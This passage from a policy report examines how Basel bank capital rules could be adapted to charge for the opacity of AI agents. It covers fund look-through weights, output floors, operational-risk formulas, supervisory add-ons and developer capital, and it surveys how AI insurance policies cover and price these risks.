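The surcharge is well designed because it lets a partly trusted model keep part of its usual advantage. However, the bank produces both calculations that the test compares. The test shows only that a simple model matches a more complicated one, which may itself be wrong. If the desk's pricing systems overvalue a position and the risk model repeats the mistake, the two will agree.

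### Assets the bank cannot look into

The clearest charge for opacity in the Basel rules applies to investments in funds. A bank that buys a share of a fund is exposed to whatever the fund owns, but may not know what that is. The Basel Committee's *Equity investments in funds* sets tiered risk weights based on how much the bank can find out about the fund's assets.

Suppose a bank invests $100 million in a fund that has no debts or derivatives. The fund holds only safe assets with a risk weight of 20%, but its mandate, the document that limits what it may buy, would let it put everything into corporate bonds of any quality. At a capital ratio of 8%, the bank's capital requirement is as follows.

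| What the bank can do | Risk weight | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| See the fund's assets, with independent verification, and calculate the weights itself | 20% | $1.6 million |
| Rely on a third party to calculate the weights | 24% | $1.92 million |
| Read the mandate but not see the assets | 150% | $12 million |
| Neither | 1,250% | $100 million |

The fund is equally safe in every row. In the third row, the bank must assume that the fund has bought the riskiest assets its mandate allows. In the last, the calculation is

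*$100 million × 1,250% × 8% = $100 million*,

so the bank holds as much capital as it would need if the whole investment became worthless. The weight is 1,250% because 12.5 is 1 divided by 0.08. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Securitisation* notes that the figure is calibrated to an 8% requirement. At the UAE's own minimum of 10.5%, the same weight would require about $131 million, which is more than the bank could lose.

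The same weight can apply to securitizations, which are securities backed by a pool of loans. The Basel Committee requires a bank to have timely information about the pool, such as how many borrowers are behind on their payments, and to understand how the deal divides losses among investors. If the securities are backed by other securitizations, the bank also needs information about the loans underlying those. A bank that cannot meet these requirements must apply the 1,250% weight, whatever the securities are worth.

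The Basel Committee's *Capital requirements for banks' equity investments in funds* states that the ladder is meant to promote careful research by banks and transparent reporting by funds. The incentive is large. In the example, a fund that opened its books would save its investor $98.4 million of capital, and a fund that refused would have trouble finding banks to invest in it. The charge applies to the bank, but it puts pressure on the fund to disclose the information it holds. A charge on companies that use AI agents could put similar pressure on the agents' developers.

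The mandate row is probably the easiest to adapt to AI. An owner who won't let outsiders examine an agent can still limit what it can do. If the closed company's bank blocked every payment above $10,000, the worst single mistake would cost $10,000 instead of $1 million, and an inspector could confirm the limit without looking inside the agent.

The rule in the last row is harder to apply to AI. A bank can lose only what it put into the fund, so the highest sensible charge is that amount. No purchase price limits the damage an AI agent can do to other people. Without a cap on the agent's permissions, the maximum possible loss may be impossible to calculate or too large for any company to hold capital against.

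### Why supervisors can enforce these rules

Each rule depends on a fact that is fairly easy to establish. A bank and its supervisor could argue for months about how risky a bond is, but they can check in an afternoon whether it traded 24 times last year. The underwriter in the previous section had no such fact to use in deciding how many of agent B's tests to credit.

The thresholds are partly arbitrary. A risk factor with 24 prices is hardly better understood than one with 23, and a bank that is one price short has a reason to arrange a small trade. To prevent this, the Basel Committee generally accepts only orderly trades of non-negligible size. Similarly, if a regulator required 30,000 tests of an AI system, the developer could easily reach that number by rewording existing tests, so the rule would have to define what counts as a separate test.

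Banks also know in advance what happens if they can't produce the required evidence. A higher capital charge applies until they do, so a supervisor doesn't have to prove that an opaque fund is dangerous. AI has no equivalent of the standardized approach yet, so a regulator who rejected a developer's estimate of its own risk would have to devise a replacement, probably over the developer's legal objections.

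Finally, banks must document and explain every exception, and supervisors can demand test results and withdraw approval of the model. Without these powers, supervisors would have to rely on the bank's own count of exceptions. The 1,250% weight is unusual because it requires only the size of the investment, so it works even when nobody can examine what is inside. An opacity charge for AI would need a similar fallback for owners who refuse all access.

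### How banks shaded their own estimates

Supervisors can inspect banks' internal models and must approve them, but this has not been enough to keep the models unbiased. The best evidence comes from loan models, whose main input is the probability that a borrower will default within a year. A lower probability reduces the capital the bank must hold.

Germany introduced this system in 2007, and supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time. For several years, a bank's estimates of default probability therefore affected its capital requirement for some loans but not others. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses this gradual approval as a natural experiment. It looks at firms that had borrowed from two banks, one that had already moved the loan to the new system and one that was still waiting for approval. Both banks were estimating the probability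 that the same firm would default in the next year.

The banks' estimates of default rates were 22% to 29% lower when they affected capital requirements, which reduced the capital required for a typical loan by 12.5% to 17.5%. Actual losses on these loans were similar or higher, and so were the interest rates, which suggests that the banks knew the loans were no safer. By a rough calculation, replacing the banks' estimates with actual default rates would have raised the capital required for all loans under the new system by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

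Banks understated risk most where they had the most to gain from it. Banks short of capital reported lower default probabilities than other banks did for the same firm in the same year. The mismatch between capital and losses was also worse under the advanced version of the system, which let banks estimate more of the inputs themselves.

The underestimation was concentrated in new loans. When an existing loan moved to the new system, its estimate did not change significantly, so banks do not seem to have simply lowered their old estimates. In 2010, the estimates for loans made in the year after the reform fell short of actual default rates by about one percentage point more than the estimates for loans made in the year before. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. They acknowledge that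 other explanations are possible, but under any of them the banks held too little capital for their risks.

Supervisors had approved all these models, but they might easily have missed a bias of this size. At the study's median default probability of 0.38%, a bank with 1,000 loans would expect about four defaults a year. If it understated that probability by a quarter, it would predict about three. One year of results can't show which estimate is right, and after several years the bank may have changed the model.

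In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2018) studied syndicated loans in the United States, which several banks make together to one borrower, and found that banks with less capital reported lower risk than their partners in the same loan. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated that the average default probability across a bank's portfolio could differ by as much as one percentage point. That was enough to improve the typical portfolio's capital ratio by up to 33%, for example from 9% to 12%.

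The effect of low capital was greater for large, risky and opaque loans. This is a problem for any scheme in which AI developers estimate their own opacity charges. Outsiders would most need an honest estimate for the systems they understood least, but those are the systems for which a developer could most safely understate it. Both studies also relied on comparing two banks' estimates for the same borrower. For a closed AI system, the developer may be the only party able to make an estimate.

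Neither study tested the four rules described above. Three of them apply to trading, where daily results make a bad forecast easier to catch. The fourth leaves a bank less room for optimistic estimates because an independent party must verify what the fund owns. The studies' findings are a better guide to AI risks that, like loan defaults, occur rarely and take a long time to appear.

### Output floors

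The Basel Committee responded by limiting how much a bank can gain from its models. Under the Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements*, a bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of what the standardized approaches would give, a limit called the output floor.

In the Basel Committee's example, a bank's models and other approved methods produce risk-weighted assets of 76, while the standardized approaches produce 140. The floor is 72.5% of 140, so the bank must use 101.5. At a ratio of 8%, this raises its minimum capital from 6.1 to 8.1, and the supervisor does not need to find out whether or how the models were biased.

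The floor's weakness is that it treats banks that estimate their risk honestly the same as banks that don't. Once it binds, a bank gains nothing by understating its risk further, but it also gains nothing by improving a good model. A floor on AI requirements would shrink the reward for openness. Suppose a regulator set a standard requirement of $500,000 for an agent like A or B. With a floor of 72.5%, A's requirement could not fall below $362,500, even though its tests support $50,000. Opening the agent to auditors would save A's owner $137,500 instead of $450,000, and the owner might decide that the audit wasn't worth its cost.

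A floor is therefore most useful when estimates are easy to manipulate and most harmful when audits are reliable. That suggests starting with a high floor for AI systems and lowering it as auditing improves. The Basel Committee's *Transitional arrangements* instead raised the floor gradually to give banks time to adjust, from 50% in January 2023 to 55% a year later, on the way to 72.5%.

Not all countries have followed. Canada's bank regulator, OSFI, adopted its version in 2023, but its *Basel III Capital Floor Technical Note* describes adoption of the wider reforms as uneven. American regulators withdrew their 2023 proposal and issued a new one in March 2026, according to EY's *US Basel III Proposal*. Countries would probably adopt an opacity charge for AI unevenly too, and developers can move to a lenient country more easily than a bank can move its branches.

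### AI models inside banks

Banks have begun to use machine learning in the models that determine their capital requirements. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has done so for credit risk. The paper comes from the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Basel Committee, but does not represent the institution's views. It discusses what supervisors should do about models that perform well but that nobody can properly explain.

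One option is to demand explanations. Several techniques produce them after a decision, for example by estimating how much an applicant's income or credit history contributed to it, or by finding the smallest change that would have reversed it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list serious problems with these techniques. An explanation may not match what the model did, and a tiny change in the input can produce a completely different one. A false explanation can also look plausible, and there is no accepted way to measure whether an explanation is correct.

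Profit-and-loss attribution could be adapted to partly address the last problem. A supervisor could use the explanation to predict the model's decisions on 250 new cases, then compare the predictions with the actual decisions. If they matched poorly, the supervisor would impose a surcharge or a ban. This would catch plainly unfaithful explanations, although a model could still behave differently on cases unlike those in the sample.

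The alternative is to accept that the model is opaque and limit the consequences. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would let banks use a complex model that falls somewhat short of the standard for explanations if it clearly and significantly outperforms simpler ones. The bank would need safeguards, such as human oversight, frequent tests of whether the model's results stay consistent, and automatic mechanisms to stop the model in extreme conditions.

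For hard-to-explain models that calculate capital, the paper suggests either limiting them to certain risks and exposures or applying a stricter output floor than the one for ordinary internal models. The stricter floor would in effect be a capital charge for opacity. The paper gives no number, but the Basel Committee's example can illustrate the effect. If the floor for hard-to-explain models were 85%, the bank's risk-weighted assets would be 119 instead of 101.5, and its minimum capital would rise by 17%. The bank could avoid the increase by switching to a model it could explain.

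This proposal has a gap, because a model that is easy to explain can still be wrong, and an unexplained model may have an excellent record on thousands of loans. Catalini and colleagues distinguish between knowing how a system works and checking what it produced. If supervisors can check a credit model's predictions against actual defaults, it would be better to base the charge on those results than on explanations. The case for charging by explainability is stronger when defaults are too rare to test the model's predictions.

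The European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, added machine learning to its guide to internal models in July 2025. It expects banks to be able to explain such models and to justify extra complexity with better performance. Banks must meet these expectations to use the model, but there is no set capital charge for falling short.

Models bought from a supplier are even harder to check, because the supplier may keep the code and training data secret. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a British survey in which half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. Of the guidelines they reviewed, the strictest on this point are from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, which says a bank must treat a third party's model as unfit for purpose if it does not fully understand the model. Japan's regulator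 is more lenient and accepts that a bank may have to rely on the best information available. Neither regulator asks the bank to hold more capital. A bank in the Emirates must therefore give up a useful model that it could perhaps have used safely with more capital, while a bank in Japan may use the model without holding any extra.

American regulators leave more of the decision to banks. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), issued jointly with two other agencies in April 2026, replaced guidance from 2011. It applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and covers traditional statistical models and some AI. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because both are "novel and rapidly evolving." Banks must decide for themselves what controls these systems need.

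The guidance is not enforceable, even for the models it covers. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, although they may still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. If an American bank used the closed company's agent to approve payments, SR 26-2 would therefore not make that agent more expensive to use than an open one. The four Basel rules would not apply either, because the agent neither forecasts trading losses nor counts as an investment. Losses from its mistakes would be operational losses, and a bank calculates its capital for those without an internal model.

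## Could operational risk capital be scaled to AI opacity?

Banks now use a fixed formula for operational risk capital, but under Basel rules from the 2000s, large banks could use their own models, a system called the Advanced Measurement Approach (AMA). The AMA is relevant to AI because regulators asked banks to quantify failures that are rare, varied and sometimes enormous, as the worst failures of an AI agent would be.

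### How the models worked

The Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* required a bank to estimate the total operational loss that it would exceed in only one year out of 1,000, known as the 99.9% yearly loss. The Committee let banks choose the method. A common one used two distributions, one for the number of losses in a year (frequency) and one for the size of each loss (severity). A computer simulated a year by drawing a number of losses, drawing a size for each and adding them up. After a million simulated years, the 1,000th largest total was the 99.9% yearly loss.

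The difficulty lies in the severity distribution, because a bank sees very few huge losses. Suppose a bank has ten losses of at least €1 million in an average year, and the probability that any one of them exceeds €*x* million is *x*^(−*a*). A lower *a* means that large losses are more common. With losses this uneven, a single disaster usually dominates the worst years, so the 99.9% yearly loss is roughly the single loss that the bank would exceed once in 1,000 years. At ten losses a year, that is the largest loss in 10,000, or

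*10,000^(1/a) million euros*.

| Value of *a* | Losses above €10 million expected in ten years | Loss exceeded once in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1.6 | €167 million |
| 1.5 | 3.2 | €464 million |
| 1.2 | 6.3 | €2,154 million |

Ten years of records would contain about 100 losses. If the true value of *a* is 1.5, the bank's estimate would typically fall between 1.2 and 1.8. Its capital could therefore differ by a factor of 13 depending on whether it happened to have two or six large losses in the decade. This also assumes that the severity formula holds far beyond the largest loss the bank has ever had.

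Waiting for more results hardly helps. If the bank's figure is right, the bank has a 99% chance of going ten years without losses above it, but if losses would actually exceed the figure once a century on average, the chance is still 90%. By the rule used earlier for clean test records, the bank would need almost 3,000 years without exceeding the figure to show that the annual probability was below one in 1,000. Pooling ten years of results from 100 banks would give 1,000 years of data, which might show that banks in general held far too little capital, but not which banks did.

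The Basel Committee warned in its rules that estimates based mainly on past losses could be unreliable where losses were few and the largest ones extreme. It said banks might then give more weight to two other inputs. One was scenario analysis, in which managers and risk experts described severe but plausible losses and estimated their size and probability. The other was a set of scores for the bank's business environment and internal controls, which could change the estimate before any loss occurred.

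A bank could have used these scores to hold more capital against opaque AI. For example, it might have scored each AI agent by the share of its payments that an independent reviewer checked, and held more capital when that share fell. The rules required the bank to justify how strongly each score affected the result and, where possible, to use measures that others could verify. But if a better score reduced capital by 10%, nobody could have shown from loss data that 10% was more accurate than 2% or 40%. For a new agent with no losses, nearly the whole estimate would have come from expert judgment.

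In its *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016), the Basel Committee proposed abolishing the AMA. It found that the models were too complex and that banks' practices varied too much to compare their results, which had damaged confidence in capital ratios. The Committee did not cite failed validation as a reason. But if ten years of data can support capital of either €167 million or €2 billion, we would expect large differences between banks.

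### The formula that replaced them

The new method, in the Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*, starts with the business indicator, a measure of the bank's size that combines interest and dividends, fees and other service income, and trading results. The bank multiplies the first €1 billion by 12%, the part between €1 billion and €30 billion by 15%, and anything above that by 18%. The sum is the business indicator component. For a bank with a business indicator of €2 billion, it is

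*€1 billion × 12% + €1 billion × 15% = €270 million*.

The bank then multiplies this by the internal loss multiplier, which depends on its past losses:

*multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (loss component / business indicator component)^0.8)*.

Here ln is the natural logarithm, *e* is about 2.718, and the loss component is 15 times the bank's average yearly operational losses over the past ten years. If the bank has lost an average of €18 million a year, its loss component is also €270 million, so the multiplier is ln(*e*), which is 1. The table shows the capital this bank would need with other loss records and the same business indicator.

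| Losses over the past ten years | Yearly average | Multiplier | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | 0.54 | €146 million |
| A third below the usual level | €12 million | 0.89 | €241 million |
| The usual level | €18 million | 1.00 | €270 million |
| The usual level and one loss of €100 million | €28 million | 1.14 | €309 million |
| The usual level and one loss of €1 billion | €118 million | 1.83 | €493 million |

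If an AI agent caused the €100 million loss, the bank would have to hold another €39 million of capital until the loss dropped out of the ten-year record. If capital costs 10% a year, holding it would cost about €39 million over the decade, in addition to the loss itself. Before the loss, the bank would have held no extra capital for the agent, however little anyone knew about it. The price of the agent wouldn't affect the requirement either, because the business indicator excludes spending on information technology.

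The second row is more worrying. If the agent makes fewer routine mistakes than the staff it replaced and cuts the bank's ordinary losses by a third, the bank's capital requirement will have fallen by €29 million after ten years. That makes sense if the agent is simply better. But if it also brings a small chance of a €1 billion loss, the requirement will have fallen while the bank's worst risk grew. The bank gets the same reduction whether the agent is opaque or auditors have thoroughly examined it.

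One part of the formula does penalize missing information. A bank whose loss records fall short of the Committee's standards cannot use a multiplier below 1, and its supervisor may impose one above 1. If its records fell short, the bank with €12 million of average losses would have to hold at least €270 million instead of €241 million and disclose that it had left out its loss data. This opacity charge applies to poor records of past losses, whereas the market-risk rules charge for missing prices before any loss has occurred.

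Supervisors would also learn little about AI from those records. The standard categories include model errors, system misoperation and external fraud, so an agent's mistakes would be spread across several, and a supervisor could not add up what AI had cost the bank. The Basel Committee had a similar problem with climate change and published guidance in 2022 on how banks could identify the losses it causes. Similar guidance for AI would take few resources to produce, and regulators would need the data for almost any charge they designed.

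### Where past losses count

The Committee lets national regulators set the multiplier to 1 for every bank. According to the *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* from ORX, an association that collects operational loss data from banks, Australia, the European Union and the United Kingdom have left out loss history, although the British rules take effect only in January 2027. Canada, Switzerland and Singapore use loss history, and India plans to. In the European Union, the bank in the example would hold €270 million both before and after the AI loss.

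Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) gave several reasons, which ORX summarizes. Capital rises more slowly than losses, so in the table a loss ten times larger adds less than six times as much capital. Old losses become less informative as a bank's business changes. Rare disasters also differ so much that one is generally a poor guide to the next. That last reason applies strongly to AI agents, whose developers may replace the underlying model several times a year.

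In March 2026, the three US federal banking agencies proposed replacing the AMA, which the largest American banks still use for one of their two capital calculations, with a version of the Basel formula. The 2023 proposal included a loss multiplier that could never fall below 1, but the agencies dropped the multiplier after criticism, as Debevoise's *Federal Banking Agencies’ Basel III Endgame Mulligan* (2026) explains. The comment period closed in June. On December 1, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected the Fed to approve the final rule that month, as Schroeder (2026) reported in *Bowman*.

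The agencies estimated that risk-weighted assets for operational risk at the nine largest banking groups would fall from $1,745 billion under the AMA to $927 billion. This overstates the relief because the banks' other calculation is usually stricter, and it includes operational losses only through the Fed's stress tests, which estimate how a bank would fare in a severe recession. After allowing for this and for planned changes to other rules, the agencies expected the capital banks need for operational risk to rise from $113 billion to $130 billion.

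Travis Hill, chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, voted for the proposal but remains skeptical that a complex standard formula can measure operational risk accurately (Hill, 2026, *Statement by Chairman Travis Hill on Risk-Based Capital Proposals*). If he is right about ordinary fraud and system failures, for which banks have decades of records, a formula for opaque AI would have even less evidence to support it.

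### Leaving the amount to the supervisor

A regulator could require banks to hold more capital for opaque AI without changing the formula. Under Pillar 2, the second layer of bank rules, supervisors review each bank and can require more capital than the formula does. The Basel Committee expects a bank's capital to match both its risks and the quality of its controls. A supervisor could therefore decide that a bank has weak controls if it lets an AI agent approve payments and cannot show how the agent behaves. The PRA prefers this kind of individual assessment to a loss multiplier.

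Supervisors can similarly impose a capital add-on on European insurers in exceptional circumstances, under Article 37 of Solvency II, the European Union's law on insurers' capital. They can do so when an insurer's governance is so poor that it cannot properly identify, measure or manage its risks, and other measures are unlikely to fix the problem soon enough. An insurer that let an AI agent settle claims and kept no usable record of the agent's decisions might well meet this test. The supervisor must review the add-on at least once a year and remove it once the insurer has corrected the problem.

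With either kind of add-on, the supervisor measures the opacity. That is better than leaving it to the bank, which would gain from a low estimate, and supervisors can demand documents and interview staff. But a supervisor inspecting the bank will learn only what the bank knows, and the developer may have shown the bank very little. Two supervisors could also reach quite different figures for the same agent, and the same lack of comparability led the Basel Committee to drop the AMA.

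Firms can challenge these decisions in court. A bank supervised by the European Central Bank can ask for an internal review and then go to the EU's courts, and Solvency II gives insurers a right to go to court. A judge is more likely to examine the supervisor's reasoning than to make a new estimate, so the supervisor would need a reason that holds up without proof of danger. "We do not know what this agent might do" is a weak basis for a €50 million charge. The supervisor would have a stronger case if it had announced in advance what evidence would lower the charge, as the Basel rules on funds do.

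Keeping an opacity charge secret can weaken the incentive it creates, because customers and investors cannot respond to a charge they don't know about. GlobalCapital's *A capital model manifesto*, an opinion piece written before the Basel formula was final, complains that European banks had stopped disclosing part of their Pillar 2 capital after the published figures helped to cause a panic among bond investors in 2016. Publishing an opacity charge could also frighten customers and investors, though an add-on for one AI agent would probably be too small to do so.

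### Capital for a specified disaster

The regulator could instead describe a disaster and ask how much the bank would lose. For example, an agent that can send up to €2 million an hour might start paying forged invoices on a Friday night. If the bank can prove that its staff would notice and stop the agent within three hours, the loss is €6 million. If it cannot, the regulator assumes that the agent runs for 48 hours and the bank loses €96 million, and the €90 million difference is the opacity charge.

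This method needs much less judgment about the agent. An inspector could slip false invoices into the system without warning and time the bank's response, and a bank that disagreed with the charge could ask for another drill. The charge would also encourage banks to spend on monitoring. At a 10% cost of capital, holding €90 million costs the bank €9 million a year, so it would gain from any monitoring system that cost less than that and reliably stopped the agent within three hours.

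That partly answers Federal Financial Analytics (2023), a consultancy that criticized the earlier American proposal. It argued that past losses are an uncertain guide to future ones and that capital could even do harm, given the importance of costly insurance and internal controls. The objection is strong when better controls leave the requirement unchanged for years, as they do under the Basel formula, but much weaker when a new control reduces the requirement as soon as an inspector has tested it.

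The regulator would still have to anticipate the right kind of failure. A bank could prepare for forged invoices and then discover that its agent had been leaking customers' account details. The regulator could use several scenarios and change them often, but this conflicts with giving banks a fair chance to object. Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Fed decided in September 2026 to seek public comment every year on its stress-test scenarios and models. Advance notice does little harm when the scenario is a recession, which no bank can prevent. But a bank that knew the details of an AI scenario could tune its agent to handle that case and little else. A sensible compromise would be to publish the method and the size of the assumed failure but keep the details of each drill secret.

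Banks would also object to holding capital twice for the same risk. The Bank Policy Institute, American Bankers Association, Financial Services Forum and Consumer Bankers Association (2026) argue that the Fed's stress tests and the proposed capital rule already overlap and make banks hold too much capital for operational risk. A regulator could meet this objection by requiring capital for the AI scenario only beyond what the bank already holds for the same kind of failure.

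### Adding opacity to the formula

The most direct approach would be to put opacity into the formula. Let *u* be the share of the bank's business that depends on AI agents without an adequate outside audit, and let *k* be a number that the regulator chooses. The requirement could then be

*capital = business indicator component × multiplier × (1 + ku)*.

If *k* is 0.5 and a fifth of the bank's business depends on such agents, the bank with a €270 million requirement would have to hold €297 million. It would no longer have to hold the extra €27 million once auditors had approved all the agents.

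The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) provides a precedent for adjusting the formula by type of activity. It ties operational risk capital to business volume but lowers it for investment management and some other services with a record of smaller losses. The agencies had evidence for that adjustment, but nobody has comparable evidence for *k*, so a value of 0.5 would be as hard to defend as 0.05 or 5.

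Auditors would measure *u*, perhaps with the assurance levels described earlier. A bank could contest an auditor's finding on a particular agent more easily than a supervisor's general impression, but it could influence *k* only by lobbying to change the rule. The bank would also have an incentive to define "depends on" narrowly. If an employee approves 500 payments a day that an agent has drafted, the agent may in practice be making the decisions.

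For banks, scenarios look like the best starting point because their results depend mostly on facts an inspector can check. Supervisors could use add-ons for dangers the scenarios miss. The formula would be the easiest to apply to thousands of banks, but the hardest to justify until regulators have records of AI losses.

### Could a capital rule reach the developers?

All these charges would fall on banks or insurers that use AI, and would affect developers only through those customers. Most AI agents work outside finance, and a developer with few financial customers could ignore them.

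AI developers have no equivalent of a bank supervisor, which can set how much capital a bank must hold and stop it paying dividends if it holds too little. A legislature would have to create one and decide what happens to a developer that falls below the minimum. A bank supervisor can arrange for another bank to take over a failing bank's deposits. If an AI regulator shut down a developer's model, thousands of businesses might lose a service they relied on that day, so the threat of a shutdown might not be credible against the largest developers.

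The Basel formula would be a poor model for setting the size of the requirement. It assumes a firm's potential losses grow with its income, which is roughly plausible for a bank's routine errors. If a regulator treated sales as the business indicator, a start-up with €50 million of sales would need only €6 million of capital, even if its model could help someone attack a power grid. A developer that gave its model away and had no other income would need none. A rule for developers would have to depend on what their systems can do and how widely people use them, both of which are harder to measure than sales. It would also have to cover the whole corporate group, or a developer could put its riskiest model in a subsidiary with few assets.

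### Would the money still be there?

A large developer's valuation is a poor guide to whether it could pay for a serious accident. Even if the company is worth hundreds of billions of dollars, most of that value is investors' expectation of future profit, which the accident could destroy within days. For this reason, bank rules start from the equity in a firm's accounts, not its share price, and generally exclude intangible assets such as goodwill.

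Even the equity in a developer's accounts can disappear when victims need it. Suppose a developer has a market value of $200 billion. It owns $30 billion of data centers and $10 billion of government bonds, and it owes $15 billion to lenders who can seize the data centers if it fails to pay. Its book equity is $25 billion. Its model then causes $20 billion of harm, and the government orders the developer to withdraw the model.

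The equity covers the claims only on paper. The developer has lost its main product and cannot raise new money, and its specialized data centers sell for only $12 billion, all of which goes to the lenders. The lenders are still owed $3 billion, so they and the victims claim $23 billion from the $10 billion of bonds. The victims get about $8.7 billion, or 43 cents for each dollar of harm.

Banks are also exposed to falling asset values, but an operational disaster at a large bank usually leaves most of its business intact. Société Générale lost €4.9 billion when one employee, Jérôme Kerviel, made unauthorized trades. Almost ten years later, the bank was still in business and the loss was about to drop out of the records that determined its capital requirement. (GlobalCapital notes that nobody outside the bank could tell how much the requirement would fall as a result.) A developer that sells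 one family of models lacks this protection, because the accident that creates the claims also destroys the income that would have paid them.

A capital rule for developers would therefore have to specify which assets they hold as well as how much equity they have. Government bonds would keep their value after an AI accident far better than data centers would. But unless the law reserved those assets for victims, a developer might use them to cover ordinary losses before an accident, or its other creditors might claim them afterwards. If the law did reserve them, the requirement would work much like a liability bond.

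## What do AI insurance policies cover and how are they priced?

A company that doesn't want to set aside its own money for an AI accident can pay an insurer to take the risk, but the offer depends heavily on the insurer. RAND, an American research organization, read the policy forms that insurers had filed with state regulators and sorted the insurers into three groups. Some exclude AI losses, some explicitly cover them, and the largest group has policies that don't mention AI (Hinton, 2026, *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, an article on RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*). One insurer can belong to different groups for different kinds of policy.

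### Policies that name AI losses

Affirmative cover comes either as a standalone AI policy or as an endorsement, which amends an existing policy. The table combines Hinton's account with *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares insurers' public descriptions of their products.

| Insurer | Form | Main losses covered |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Performance and liability cover | Models that perform worse than expected, false answers, bias, breaches of privacy or copyright, harmful content |
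| Armilla, backed by the Lloyd's market in London | Standalone policy | False answers and broader AI liability |
| AIUC | Standalone policy tied to a certificate | False answers, data leaks, copyright claims, mistaken actions by agents |
| AXA XL | Endorsement for firms that build their own AI | Poisoned training data, use of data without the rights to it, violations of the EU's AI Act |
| Coalition | Endorsement | AI-related security failures, and fraudulent payment instructions, including deepfakes |

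Munich Re's product is the oldest, and since 2018 its main selling point has been cover for model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as real-world data becomes less like the training data. For example, if a developer promises that its software will catch 95% of forged invoices, the insurer could agree to pay if it catches fewer. The insurer needs good data on how many forgeries the software catches, but it does not need to know how the model works.

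The narrower products would leave the payment companies from the opening example with large gaps in cover. Coalition's endorsement might pay if a forged invoice fooled the agent, but probably not if the agent sent money to the wrong supplier on its own. More products are becoming available, though. Leung and colleagues also used product material from Testudo, another firm selling AI cover, and in September 2026 the insurer CFC added AI cover to its intellectual property policy (Recamara, 2026, *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy*).

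Trout and colleagues put the highest limits on standalone policies at $50 million. They consider this a tenth or a hundredth of what the largest corporate users will need, and describe the products as expensive, scarce and often narrow. (Trout works for AIUC.)

Prices are harder to compare than limits. RAND found no standalone AI policies, and so no standalone prices, in the admitted market, where American insurers file their policy forms and usually their rates with state regulators. In a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, more than 90% of businesses said they needed AI cover, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. For a firm that now pays $100,000 a year, 10% is $10,000, the cost of two failures by agent A or B in the earlier example. Interest was higher among firms that used AI heavily or had already had a serious incident,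 which is an early hint of adverse selection.

### What AIUC tests before it insures

AIUC comes closest to selling insurance with an opacity charge. At its launch in July 2025, it said that audit results would determine whether a customer could get cover and at what price, according to Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed to Help Enterprises Deploy AI* (2025). Fortune (2025) also reported that the price would reflect how safe the system was.

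The audits follow AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1. Limebear, in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, counts 51 requirements and 130 controls, half of them mandatory. Limebear works for ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that holds the certificate. A vendor first fixes any gaps in its safeguards and policies. AIUC then runs thousands of simulated attacks on the working product to try to make it leak data, invent answers or misuse its tools, and an outside auditor decides whether it passes. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the full audit is annual.

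ElevenLabs was the first company to put an AIUC-1-backed policy into effect, after 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. If the tests were spread evenly, each category had about 417. By the rule used earlier for clean records, an agent that passed all 417 could still fail up to one attack in 140. An underwriter can use that limit to assess an agent under attack, but can't infer from it how often customers will attack the agent or how often it fails in ordinary use.

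Certification can be quick for companies that build on a certified platform. Limebear reports that an Italian property website certified its voice agent in four weeks, with less than two hours of engineering work to set up the tests. Needing so little time and work makes it easier for small firms to open their systems, but it may also leave an insurer with many certified customers on one platform, all exposed to the same flaw.

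The arrangement has a conflict of interest. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, while the vendor chooses the auditor and decides which agent to certify. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before 2008, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders reply that a lax certificate would cost them money when the agent failed. That gives them a reason to be strict, but how strong a reason depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. *Why You Should Join The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, a promotional profile, describes the policies as backed by an insurance carrier, so someone else may bear at least part of the loss.

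### The exclusions

Most American businesses have general liability insurance, which pays when they injure people, damage property or commit certain other wrongs, such as defamation. Many insurers base these policies on standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026, ISO introduced three optional endorsements that exclude losses arising out of generative AI, according to Verisk's description in Insurance Journal (2026).

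| Form | What the insurer no longer covers if generative AI is the cause |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under the cover for products and completed work |

The broad definition of generative AI includes any system that learns from data and can create content or responses. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a miscalibrated vision system that lets thousands of defective products leave a factory. The system's only output may be "pass" or "fail," and a court would have to decide whether that is a response. Trout and colleagues object that the definition also fails to distinguish programs that only answer questions from agents that act on their own.

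W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, went further with an exclusion that applies to policies for directors and officers, professional errors, and the management of benefit plans. It removes coverage for claims over the use or development of AI, content made with AI, failure to detect AI content made by others, and the insured company's own rules on AI. Hinton points out that it would also bar claims against an executive who exaggerated what the company's AI could do.

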